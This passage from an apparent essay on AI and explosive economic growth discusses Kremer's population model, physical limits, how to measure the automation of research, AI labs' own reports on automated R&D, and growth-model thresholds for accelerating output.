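An overall β of −1 means a singularity. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday*, fitted a similar equation to past population figures and extrapolated it to an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. Kremer presumes that they were joking. But the equation did well for a surprisingly long time. In 1994, about halfway to the date, population was slightly ahead of its schedule, as Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*

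By then the growth rate had been falling for more than two decades. Kremer's full model explains why. Population can only grow as fast as people have children, so once technology improves faster than that, income per person rises. Rising income at first speeds up population growth, because fewer people die young, but at high incomes the demographic transition sets in and population growth falls, which ends the acceleration.

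Scott Alexander (2019), in the blog post *1960*, calls 1960 the year the singularity was "cancelled". He suggests that AI could restore Kremer's loop by turning money into researchers, and Davidson argues the same. History supports this argument only to the extent that the loop caused the earlier acceleration.

### Poor data and separate epochs

World population figures for dates as early as 10,000 BC are estimates. Kremer argues that random errors in them work against his result, since an estimate that is too low in one period makes growth look too fast in the next. He found the same pattern in three other sets of estimates, but long-run data sets share many of their sources. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, traces all of Angus Maddison's population estimates before 1500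 largely to one atlas from 1978, which is also Kremer's main source. For still earlier dates, Kremer used figures by Edward Deevey. According to Hanson (2000), Deevey cited no sources for these figures, and they were never peer reviewed.

Ancient output is even less certain. DeLong built a series for world output by combining Kremer's population figures with estimates of income per person. To fill the gap in the income data, he used a linear relation observed between about 1850 and 1950. A curve that fits this series well therefore partly fits DeLong's assumptions. On Equitable Growth, DeLong warns that the agreement among the population estimates does not make them correct.

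Better data might not support the single curve, because the curve fits even Kremer's own numbers badly in the distant past. He estimates that annual growth rises by half a percentage point per billion people. Starting from 4 million people in 10,000 BC, that gives about 5 million by AD 1, but his table lists 170 million. The regression still fits well overall because ancient growth rates were so close to zero that even large proportional errors barely affect the fit. Population grew far faster after 10,000 BC than the modern relation implies, and farming is the obvious candidate for the cause.

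*Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides the record into hunting, farming and industrial epochs, each with a constant growth rate about a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson says this "weakly suggests" that within a century a new epoch could begin in which output doubles in days. At 4 per cent growth, output doubles every 17 or 18 years, so growth a hundred times faster would double it about every two months. But the pattern rests on only two transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry.

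David Roodman's 2020 study instead looks for one simple statistical model of world output over this whole history. Erdil and Besiroglu cite it and a 2020 critique by Ben Garfinkel as part of a reasonable debate about how good the data are and how closely models of gradual acceleration fit them.

Research on TFP also suggests that growth came in separate epochs. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that TFP rises by constant amounts, as it would if β were 1, and that these amounts became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) again finds that constant amounts fit the data better than constant percentages.

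The two readings of history lead to different forecasts. If Kremer's loop drove growth throughout, machines that restored the loop would make growth accelerate again. If growth comes in epochs, AI might bring a single jump to a higher constant rate, or no new epoch at all. Kremer's evidence shows that growth rates can rise enormously, but it is much less useful for predicting the path they would take next time.

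### Infinity and physical limits

No economy can produce an infinite amount, so a model that predicts infinite output must fail before the predicted date. Ord notes that physicists treat infinities as signs that some process missing from the model takes over. For world population, that process was the move to smaller families. For AI, it might be a minimum time between generations of AI, or a limit on how efficient chips and algorithms can become.

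Some measures can become infinite. For example, the average time between a machine's errors becomes infinite when the machine stops making errors. An AI system could therefore reach a singularity on such a measure while other abilities and GDP grew at an ordinary pace.

Energy and materials limit total output. The solar system has one star, and an economy that spread beyond it could expand no faster than light, so the volume within its reach would grow at most with the cube of time. This corresponds to a β of one third. After 300 years of such expansion, that volume would be growing by only 1 per cent a year.

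Steady growth runs into the same limits, since at 2 per cent a year output would be about 10^86 times as large after 10,000 years. Physical limits are therefore not an objection to explosive growth in particular. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that critics who appeal to these limits rarely work out how much growth they allow. Chalmers thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits on information processing.

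Acceleration matters more when the ceiling is higher. In the earlier example, a quantity triples every year at first, with β at −0.1. Suppose it follows the equation until it hits its ceiling. If the ceiling is a hundred times the starting level, the quantity reaches it in 3.4 years, compared with 4.2 years at constant growth. If the ceiling is a billion times the starting level, it takes 8 years instead of 19.

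## What it means to automate research

Whether growth accelerates in these models depends largely on the automation share f, the fraction of research tasks that machines perform. But people use "automation" to mean quite different changes, and they measure it in ways that give very different values of f.

### Tools, tasks and replacement

In the idea production function, an AI tool that triples every researcher's speed has the same effect as tripling the number of researchers, so it raises growth only temporarily. Unless the tool keeps improving, research effort can still grow only as fast as the number of researchers.

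Machines can also take over some tasks completely. A simple way to model this is

S = M^f × H^(1 − f)

where S is research effort, M is the amount of machine work and H is the number of human researchers. If f is 0.25, doubling the machine work raises research effort by 19 per cent, and doubling the researchers raises it by 68 per cent. If f is 0.9, the figures are 87 and 7 per cent. Since firms can build more machines out of current output, a higher f makes research depend more on the input that can multiply.

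If f reaches 1, H drops out of the equation and machines replace the researcher. Cunningham and colleagues define a related idea, "automatability", as the point at which AI can autonomously make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at the same cost. A system that matched a researcher who costs $2,000 a day would not qualify if it cost $200,000 a day to run. A laboratory could reach this point and still employ researchers, because of regulation or slow adoption.

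Other definitions are much looser. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a Georgetown University research centre, defines "AI R&D automation" as any use of AI that speeds up AI research and development (R&D). By this definition, an AI company can have automated its research even if people still do most of it.

The formula for S assumes that extra machine work can make up for scarce human work. This fails when every task is essential and each has to wait for the one before. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, eight of which are spent writing code. If AI writes the code instantly, the project still takes two weeks, and no further improvement in coding will shorten it. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, encountered this limit when Claude began to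 produce code faster than people could review it.

### Shares of tasks, cost and results

Suppose a research project has ten tasks that each cost $1,000 when people do them, and machines take over nine of them at $10 each. Machines then do 90 per cent of the tasks but account for only 8 per cent of the cost, $90 out of $1,090.

It makes more sense to ask how much less the laboratory would discover without the machines than what share of the results is theirs. That share has no definite value, because the project needs all ten tasks and would produce nothing without either the machines or the people. With the machines, the laboratory's old budget of $10,000 pays for nine projects instead of one. Results rise ninefold if the extra eight are as good as the first, but by less if the laboratory was already working on its best idea.

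The exponent f corresponds to the share of cost, for the same reason that the exponents on labour and capital equal their shares of income. For f to be 0.9 in this example, the laboratory would have to buy a hundred times as much machine work at the low price, so that it again spent $1,000 on each task. A chemist might well screen a hundred times as many molecules by computer, but few projects need a hundred times as much code. If laboratories have little use for the extra work, a formula with f at 0.9 overstates what more machines would achieve.

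Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimated the machine share of cost in computer vision research. They collected 151 deep-learning models, published between 2012 and 2021, that classify images or detect objects. They recorded each model's performance and the computing it used, and inferred its authors' ability from their publication records. Among models from the same year, 1 per cent more computing was associated with 0.15 to 0.18 per cent faster progress across the two tasks, and 1 per cent more human ability with 0.28 to 0.30 per cent faster progress. A laboratory that allocated its budget efficiently would therefore spend 34 to 37 per cent of it on computing. In most fields of American science and engineering, equipment and software account for less than 20 per cent of research spending.

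In their growth model, a higher capital share raises growth permanently. A growing economy buys more computing for its scientists, who then find more ideas, and the ideas make the economy grow faster. If all American research became as capital-intensive as computer vision, productivity would grow by 2.1 to 2.4 per cent a year, up from an average of 1.2 per cent between 1948 and 2021. Growth then stays at the new rate rather than continuing to accelerate.

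The size of that gain depends on β, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Besiroglu and his coauthors set β at 0.5, and with that value a rise in the capital share from 20 to 37 per cent nearly doubles growth. In their model, where technology multiplies only labour, β would have to be about 1 to match the r of 0.32 from American history. The same rise in the capital share would then increase growth by about half.

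Computer vision may also be a favourable case, because labelled images are plentiful. Extra computing may achieve less in fields such as protein structure, where each data point can require a costly experiment. A high capital share also doesn't by itself mean that machines have taken over researchers' tasks. For example, an expensive telescope raises the capital share of astronomy even though astronomers still do the research.

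### From a question to a new drug

The development of a new drug shows how uneven automation can be within one project.

| Step | What it involves | What AI does now |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Choosing a disease and deciding what a useful drug would do | Summarises earlier research; people choose |
| Hypothesis | Proposing a protein to target and a molecule that might act on it | Predicts protein structures; suggests and ranks molecules |
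| Design | Planning tests of whether the molecule works and is safe | Drafts plans and writes analysis code |
| Experiment | Making the molecule and testing it in cells, animals and patients | Runs simulations and some laboratory robots; most physical work remains |
| Interpretation | Judging whether the results support the hypothesis | Analyses data well, but is weaker at judging what the data prove |
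| Adoption | Winning approval, manufacturing the drug, persuading doctors to use it | Helps with documents; regulators and doctors decide |

AI helps most with the steps done on a computer. Suppose a drug needs four years of laboratory work and six years of trials and approval. If AI cuts the four years to one, the drug arrives after seven years instead of ten, even though the first stage is now four times as fast.

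AI could raise the number of new drugs without automating clinical trials. If one candidate in ten passes its trials, and AI helps researchers choose better molecules, raising that to two in ten, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs. The share of tasks that machines perform would hardly change. A forecast for drug research therefore needs evidence on how AI affects the number of successful drugs, as well as a list of the tasks it can automate.

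For a few months, economists thought they had such evidence from a neighbouring field. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 working paper by the MIT doctoral student Aidan Toner-Rodgers, described 1,018 scientists in the materials laboratory of a large American company. The company had supposedly introduced an AI tool that suggested new compounds to randomly chosen teams at different times. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44 per cent more materials and filed 39 per cent more patents, and their work led to 17 per cent more new product prototypes.

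In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Its figures therefore can't support a forecast. The paper had seemed to measure the effect of AI on a working laboratory all the way from ideas to products, which is very hard to do. It also reported that the best scientists gained most because they were better at judging which of the tool's suggestions to pursue. That may still be true, but the paper is not evidence for it.

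The remaining evidence is less direct. A 2020 study by Bianchini and colleagues, which Besiroglu and his coauthors cite, found that papers using deep learning received more citations on average and were more likely to become big hits, but combined existing knowledge in less novel ways. These findings are correlations, and stronger research teams may have adopted deep learning first.

More recent evidence comes from tests of AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps and use software on their own. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of agents on scientific research tasks, according to the trade publication R&D World. The previous version, Fable 5, had scored 24.7 per cent. The gap is far larger than the standard error of about 4 points, though Anthropic ran the test itself. But a test score can't replace the lost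 estimate, because it doesn't measure how many more materials or drugs a laboratory would discover with AI.

### Agents attempting whole projects

AI research is the easiest field in which to test the whole sequence, because its experiments run on computers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet published, so the agents could not look up the answers. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

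One question concerned the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from a model's training data. For each question, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for running the model, separate credit for experiments, and internet access. It could delegate work to other agents and send drafts to AI reviewers.

Both papers clearly failed, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, but the agents completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with human help on only one software fault. The reviewers found the agents' initial hypotheses similar to their own. Before the experiment, 9 of the 11 colleagues who answered a survey question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

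The agents struggled with design and interpretation. They tested their most ambitious ideas on small, hand-made datasets, saw them fail, and dropped them within ten hours. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. A reviewer objected that the other had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no useful signal existed. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance over many rounds of revision, and they responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the study. Each finished with more than half its model budget unspent.

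Two projects are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures. Stronger models have appeared since. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how much progress in AI depends on open-ended questions like these rather than on steady improvement on a known measure.

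AI agents do far better when someone else has defined success. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude rewrites the code that trains a small AI model to make it run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. In another experiment, agents looked for ways for a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

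So the boundary runs roughly between tasks with a score and tasks that need judgement. AI researchers interviewed two years earlier for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected something similar, as they considered engineering easier to automate than generating ideas. The boundary may be moving. Anthropic took 129 moments at which its researchers had gone down an unproductive path and asked Claude models what to do next. A second Claude model, given the outcome of each session, rated the AI's suggestion above the researcher's in 51 per cent of cases for the best model of November 2025, and in 64 per cent for the best of April 2026. The researcher had chosen badly in every case, so the figures don't show that the AI has better judgement in general.

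### What the laboratories report

AI companies now publish measures of how far they have automated their own research. Several of these measures use a list by the research organisation Epoch AI, which divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how automated each one is from 0 to 5. At level 3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and at level 5 it needs no person.

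Anthropic says that Claude performed 26 per cent of its AI research and development at level 4 in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90 per cent was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5. Anthropic based these figures on Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The 26 per cent is a share of work that a person still supervises. Entering it in a growth model as an f of 0.26 would be a mistake without knowing how much labour the supervision takes and how much the work contributes to better AI models.

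OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

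OpenAI also reports that its research staff use 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Agents therefore account for about three quarters of the total working time, but running time is a poor guide to cost or results. The median researcher uses more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth of users use more than $7,000. If a researcher costs $2,000 a day, AI accounts for about 23 per cent of the combined cost for the median researcher and 78 per cent for the heaviest users, excluding the computers that run the experiments. High-level planning is a minimal part of what the agents write.

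Anthropic's figures show the same gap between work and results. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI had raised their output about fourfold. Yet the company's August 2026 risk report concluded that its research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). These figures don't necessarily conflict, because faster coding doesn't speed up the rest of a project and people may misjudge how much AI helps them.

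All of these measures come from companies with a commercial interest in the results, and outsiders cannot easily check them. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged it weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Earlier METR research had also shown that it is hard to get people to report accurately how AI affects their work.

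Economists would most like to know what fraction of technical advances AI produces, and how research spending is split among people, experiments and running AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, want governments to consider requiring companies to report both in a standard form. Until companies do, f for AI research is largely a guess, and there is even less evidence for drugs and materials.

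## Automating research, production or both

Growth models can show how high the automation share would have to be for growth to keep accelerating, even without a good measurement of that share. This threshold depends on whether machines replace people in research, in the production of goods and services, or in both. The simplest case has a single technology, A, that raises productivity everywhere. Davidson and colleagues extend the analysis to several technologies that speed up one another's improvement.

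### Machines that build machines

Much of the later work builds on *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* by Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017; published as a book chapter in 2019). It treats AI as the latest stage in two centuries of automation and starts from a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira. In that model, output requires many tasks, some done by people and some by machines. When machines take over a task, the exponent on capital in the Cobb–Douglas function rises and the exponent on labour falls.

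Output per worker then grows at the rate of TFP growth divided by the exponent on labour, because better technology raises output and some of the extra output is invested in more machines. With TFP growth of 1.33 per cent and a labour exponent of two thirds, output per worker grows at the familiar 2 per cent. If machines took over a quarter of the work people still do, the exponent would fall to one half and growth would rise to 2.67 per cent.

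This prediction fits history poorly. Two centuries of automation should have raised both growth and the capital share, but both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggest that new tasks for people may have appeared as fast as machines took over old ones. Aghion and colleagues explore another explanation, that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one. In that case, the work people still do limits overall growth, which can't explode while any essential task needs people. The calculations below assume an elasticity of exactly one, which allows growth to explode even if some essential tasks still need people, so they favour acceleration.

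If machines do all the work in production, labour drops out of the production function, which becomes Y = A × K. Twice as many machines produce twice as much, including twice as many new machines. Suppose each $100 of machines produces $50 of output a year, the economy invests 20 per cent of its output, and 5 per cent of machines wear out each year. Investment then adds 10 per cent to the stock of machines each year and wear removes 5 per cent, so the stock grows by 5 per cent a year for ever.

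Growth is steady only if technology, A, stays constant. If A doubles, the same investment adds 20 per cent to the capital stock each year, and growth rises to 15 per cent. A rises slowly if people still do all the research. If it grows by 0.3 per cent a year, as it would with 1 per cent more researchers each year, growth in the example rises from 5.3 to 7.1 per cent over fifty years. Aghion and colleagues call this a "Type I" explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. Their "Type II" explosion is a finite-time singularity, in which output becomes infinite by a finite date.

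### Machines that do research

In Aghion and colleagues' second example, people still produce all the goods and machines do all the research. Better technology raises output, higher output lets people build more machines, and the machines find more ideas. Aghion and colleagues prove that output becomes infinite at a definite date if β is below 1.

The proof does not apply at the estimate of 3.1 for the American economy. Aghion and colleagues raise this objection themselves. If ideas are getting harder to find because researchers need ever more years to learn what is already known, an AI that can absorb the whole literature may avoid the problem. But it can't if the easy discoveries are gone. In that case, they write, AI may help researchers search, but it wouldn't change what there is to discover.

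### Deriving the condition

In their third example, machines take over part of production and part of research. One can derive a simple condition for explosive growth by tracing the effects of an improvement in technology around the economy. Let w be the labour share before automation, and let f_P and f_R be the cost-weighted fractions of people's work that machines take over in production and research, respectively.

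1. Automation lowers the exponent on labour in production from w to w × (1 − f_P). The exponent on capital rises by the same amount.
2. In the long run, the stock of machines grows in proportion to output. Technology that is 1 per cent better therefore eventually raises output by 1 / (w × (1 − f_P)) per cent.
3. If the economy spends a constant fraction of its output on research machines, output that is 1 per cent higher buys 1 per cent more machine work. Research effort rises by f_R per cent.
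4. Research effort that is 1 per cent higher eventually raises technology by r per cent.

Multiplying these together, a 1 per cent improvement in technology eventually produces a further improvement of

r × f_R / (w × (1 − f_P)) per cent

If this is below 1, each round of improvement is smaller than the last and the rounds add up to a finite gain. If it is above 1, each round is larger than the last. Growth therefore explodes when

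f_P + f_R × r / w > 1

A lower labour share makes the condition easier to meet because machines already account for more of production. A higher r increases the effect of automating research.

Aghion and colleagues illustrate their version with an example in which machines do half the work in production and half the work in research, and β is 0.5. Each 1 per cent improvement then produces a further 2 per cent, so growth explodes. If β is 3.1 instead, a 1 per cent improvement produces only a further 0.32 per cent.

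### What the numbers give

If r is 0.32 and the labour share is 0.6, slightly below the two thirds used earlier, automating all research and no production makes the left-hand side of the condition 0.32/0.6, or 0.53. Growth doesn't explode, because each improvement leads to a smaller one. A 1 per cent improvement leads to a further 0.53 per cent, then 0.28 per cent, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.53), or about 2.1 per cent.

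Long-run growth rises by the same factor. The table assumes that the population and the number of human researchers both grow by 1 per cent a year.

| Research automated | Production automated | Left-hand side | Long-run growth of income per person (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 0.5 |
| All | None | 0.53 | 1.1 |
| None | Half | 0.50 | 1.1 |
| Half | Half | 0.77 | 2.3 |
| All | 40% | 0.93 | 8.0 |
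| All | Half | 1.03 | Keeps rising |

Automating research alone roughly doubles long-run growth, to 1.1 per cent, compared with an economy whose research effort grows only as fast as its population. That is still below today's rate, which depends on research effort growing much faster than the population. If the population stopped growing, growth would eventually stop in every case below the line.

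If all of research is automated, growth becomes explosive once about 47 per cent of production is automated too. Just past that threshold, growth is explosive only in the mathematical sense, because it accelerates very slowly. With half of production automated, technology growing at 1 per cent a year would take about two centuries to reach 2 per cent, even if the stock of machines always kept pace with output.

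The threshold is sensitive to r. If research is fully automated, these are the fractions of production that must follow:

| r | Source of the estimate | Production needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | Bloom and colleagues | 47% |
| 0.40 | Bloom and colleagues, with faster growth of researchers' wages | 33% |
| 0.59 | Full correction for falling research ability | 2% |

The highest value puts an economy with automated research almost exactly on the line. It may also be the most relevant to AI, because a laboratory that expands by running more copies of its best AI system would not face the decline in ability that Ekerdt and Wu found among people. But this r comes from applying their correction to an estimate by other economists, so it is subject to the uncertainty of both.

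### Why production matters more

Trammell and Korinek (2023) review this literature in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and find that fully automating production raises growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, because machines can then replicate themselves. Automating research alone may not be enough to produce this effect.

If someone can build a machine that does all human work, however expensive, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying, even if its price never falls. Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation will probably arrive at some point, though this argument doesn't establish when.

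For automating research alone, they use an r of one third and find that long-run growth rises from a third to half of the population growth rate, an increase of 50 per cent. In the table above, it more than doubles. Their model applies technology only to labour, whereas TFP multiplies both labour and capital, so the same percentage improvement adds less to output in their model. Bloom and his coauthors measured TFP, so the larger effect in the table is more consistent with their estimate.

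The long-run growth rate also leaves out a possibly very large jump at the start. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate that a human brain performs about 10^15 computations a second. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That computing capacity has been doubling every ten months. Even a small fraction of it could multiply research effort within a few years, and the resulting burst of discoveries might include ways to automate production.

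A permanent doubling of research effort eventually raises output by about 45 per cent if the extra output buys no further research. If machines do the research and a constant fraction of output pays for them, the extra output buys more research, and the same initial doubling eventually raises output by about 120 per cent.

Trammell and Korinek also give reasons why r might differ for machines. People can expand research only by adding separate brains, which exchange information slowly. An AI laboratory could build larger systems instead, which might reduce the parallelization penalty. But research may need information that comes only from using products in the real world, and a million virtual researchers would then have to wait for the economy to produce it. If some experiments have to follow one another, there may even be a maximum rate of progress, regardless of the number of researchers.

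AI may also weaken the incentive to do research. In one family of models, an inventor earns a profit only until a better invention arrives. In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues consider innovations that take two steps, the first done by machines and the second by people. If AI speeds up the first step, each invention becomes obsolete sooner and people have less reason to invest in the second step. In the extreme case, innovation and growth fade away. This matters most for research that private firms do for profit, since governments can pay for research that earns nothing.

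### The case for tenfold growth

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI able to replace people across the economy could make world output grow by 30 per cent a year. Their main argument has six steps:

1. AI can do nearly all the work people do, at an affordable cost.
2. Firms can then buy more workers out of current output, in the form of computers and robots.
3. Doubling all the physical inputs roughly doubles output.
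4. Research continues to improve technology, with an r of about 0.32.
5. Growth therefore accelerates.
6. It passes 30 per cent a year before anything stops it.

The condition for the fifth step is r + d > 1, where d is the percentage by which output rises when every input that spending can increase rises by 1 per cent. If r is 0.32, d must exceed 0.68. This is the same threshold as before, since automating 47 per cent of production raises the exponent on capital from 0.4 to 0.68.

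If the third step holds exactly, d is 1 and any positive r is enough, so the argument would hold even if returns to research were much worse than Bloom and his coauthors found. The first step matters more, because it assumes most of what is in dispute about AI. The sixth step does not follow from the others, because growth can accelerate and still be slow.

A second argument, from Erdil and Besiroglu, helps to fill that gap. They hold technology constant and ask how fast the economy could add AI workers. Using the same estimate of the brain's computing power and the prices of recent chips, they calculate that an AI worker equivalent to a human would cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that saved and invested 20 per cent of its output would grow by more than 30 per cent a year.

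The result depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker. If matching a brain takes 10^16 computations a second, which is within the range of estimates, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save all its output. The cost estimate also leaves out robots, which cost about $100,000 each for tasks such as spot welding. If every AI worker needed one, the required saving rate would be above 80 per cent. The $15,000 figure also assumes that a chip lasts three years. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if the stock loses 30 per cent of its value a year, the required saving rate doubles to 40 per cent.

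They reply that the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, so it falls tenfold in a little over eight years. Robots may also become cheaper as factories make more of them. The argument is therefore stronger for AI that arrives in the 2040s than for AI that arrives soon, and for office work than for construction or nursing.

They also argue that output could grow by more than 30 per cent a year during a single jump, even if people kept some tasks. How large the jump could be depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

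### Land and energy

Machines need space, materials and power, and the Earth's size is fixed. If land has a fixed share of income, however small, d falls below 1. Trammell and Korinek put the income share of all natural resources below 5 per cent.

At that share, fixed resources still allow fast growth. If machines do all the work in production, output growth equals TFP growth divided by 0.05, so output grows 20 times as fast as TFP. TFP growth of 1.3 per cent would give steady growth of 26 per cent a year, which is close to tenfold growth without an explosion. If machines also do more than about 16 per cent of research, a 1 per cent improvement in technology leads to a further improvement of more than 1 per cent, and growth accelerates despite the fixed land.

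The share of income going to land and energy might not stay at 5 per cent. If machines are a poor substitute for these resources, the share will keep rising as machines multiply. Even with research fully automated, growth would stop accelerating when the share reached r, or about a third, and would then slow.

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that output could rise at least a hundredfold even if each unit of output needed as much land and energy as today. Sunlight delivers about a thousand times as much energy as the world uses, by one of their estimates, and buildings and roads cover around 1.5 per cent of habitable land. An economy growing at 30 per cent a year would expand a hundredfold in less than 18 years. Land and energy limits therefore allow growth at that rate, but only for a short period unless technology also reduces the resources needed per unit of output. The calculation treats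 nearly all habitable land as available for building, although people use much of it for farming.

Population growth once held back the economy in a similar way, after economic growth had sped up about 30-fold since the beginning of agriculture. Erdil and Besiroglu use that one case to estimate a 40 per cent chance that a new bottleneck appears before growth speeds up another tenfold. They then lower this to "unlikely" (10 to 33 per cent on their scale) because present estimates put d well above 0.68.

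### Slow investment

Factories, power stations and chip plants take years to build. Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays of a few years reduce growth only slightly in their model, as long as the world can expand its stock of capital by 30 per cent a year. They cite China as a precedent, which sustained growth of around 10 per cent a year and peaked at about 15 per cent. To reach 30 per cent, the world would have to double China's peak rate, with AI helping to plan and build.

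China could buy foreign equipment and copy methods that worked elsewhere, while a world economy growing at 30 per cent would have to make all its own equipment and often design it first. China's record shows that very fast investment is possible, but it is weak evidence that the whole world could invest twice as fast.

### Regulation

Governments could limit the computing power used to train AI, ban AI from certain kinds of work, or prevent companies from using copyrighted data. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules are unlikely to block tenfold growth for decades. Countries that restricted AI would give up enormous gains in income and military power, and better algorithms and cheaper chips would make AI easier to train in secret. They expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it, more than the regulation of nuclear energy.

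From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain tried to keep its industrial technology from rivals by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. But Britain encouraged the use of these machines at home, whereas a government that requires a human doctor or judge restricts the use of AI within its own territory, where enforcement is easier. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that there are few precedents, because hardly any technology has promised to raise output tenfold.

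In the one-technology model, with research fully automated and r at 0.32, growth would explode unless such rules reserved more than 53 per cent of today's production work for people. A much smaller share would be enough if the elasticity of substitution between tasks were below one. Unreliable AI that needed human supervision would have the same effect as a legal requirement.

### Slow adoption

Even a huge gain in output need not mean fast growth if it is spread over many years. A ten-thousandfold rise works out to growth of 12 per cent a year if spread evenly over 80 years, or 30 per cent a year over 35 years.

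Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that the transition could last 80 years. On the largest estimate they consider plausible, training AI that can automate everything takes about ten billion times as much computing as training AI that first makes a visible difference to the economy. Even then, they expect growing investment and better chips and software to close the gap within 30 to 40 years. They also expect much of the gain to come at the end, when machines take over the last tasks that had been holding back the others. Jones draws a less optimistic conclusion from the same mechanism, since the large gains have to wait until machines have taken over the vast majority of such tasks.

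The computing estimate concerns when AI could do the work. Firms would still have to reorganise around it, and customers, insurers and courts would have to accept it. Slow adoption could keep growth below 30 per cent a year even if the technology arrived on schedule, especially if the total gain were closer to a hundredfold. A hundredfold gain spread over 40 years is again 12 per cent a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu give scarce inputs, regulation, slow automation and unreliable AI each a 10 to 33 per cent chance of blocking tenfold growth. If the four were independent, the chance that none blocked it would be between 20 and 66 per cent. They argue that the obstacles are likely to occur together, because very capable AI would help to overcome all of them, and this raises the chance that none blocks it. They judge tenfold growth this century about as likely as not, provided that AI able to do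 most human work arrives.

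## Feedback between software, chips and the economy

The condition in the previous section treats technology as a single quantity, but AI depends on at least two technologies, software and chips. Progress in either one lets machines do more work in every field, including its own. Davidson and colleagues model this as an innovation network, a set of research fields in which progress in one raises the productivity of research in others. Tom Davidson, who wrote the 2021 report on explosive growth, works at the research organisation Forethought. His coauthors, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, are economists, and Korinek has since joined the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic.

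### Two technologies that improve each other

The simplest network has two fields. Better chips help people write software, because experiments run faster, and better software helps people design chips. With a fixed number of researchers in each field,

growth rate of software = chips^a / software^β₁

growth rate of chips = software^b / chips^β₂

The exponents *a* and *b* measure the spillovers. If chips become 1 per cent better, software progress speeds up by *a* per cent. As before, β₁ and β₂ measure how quickly ideas get harder to find in each field.

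If chips become 1 per cent better and stay that way, software grows faster than it otherwise would until it is a/β₁ per cent better. At that point, further improvements have become hard enough to cancel the help from the chips. In the same way, each 1 per cent improvement in software eventually makes chips b/β₂ per cent better. Growth explodes if an improvement comes back larger than it started, which happens when

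a × b > β₁ × β₂

Suppose both betas are 0.5 and both spillovers are 0.6. Progress in each field would slow down without the spillover from the other. With the spillovers, a 1 per cent improvement in chips makes software 1.2 per cent better, which makes chips another 1.44 per cent better. The explosion is still slow. If both technologies start out growing at 2 per cent a year, they behave like one technology with an overall β of −0.1 and take 500 years to reach infinity.

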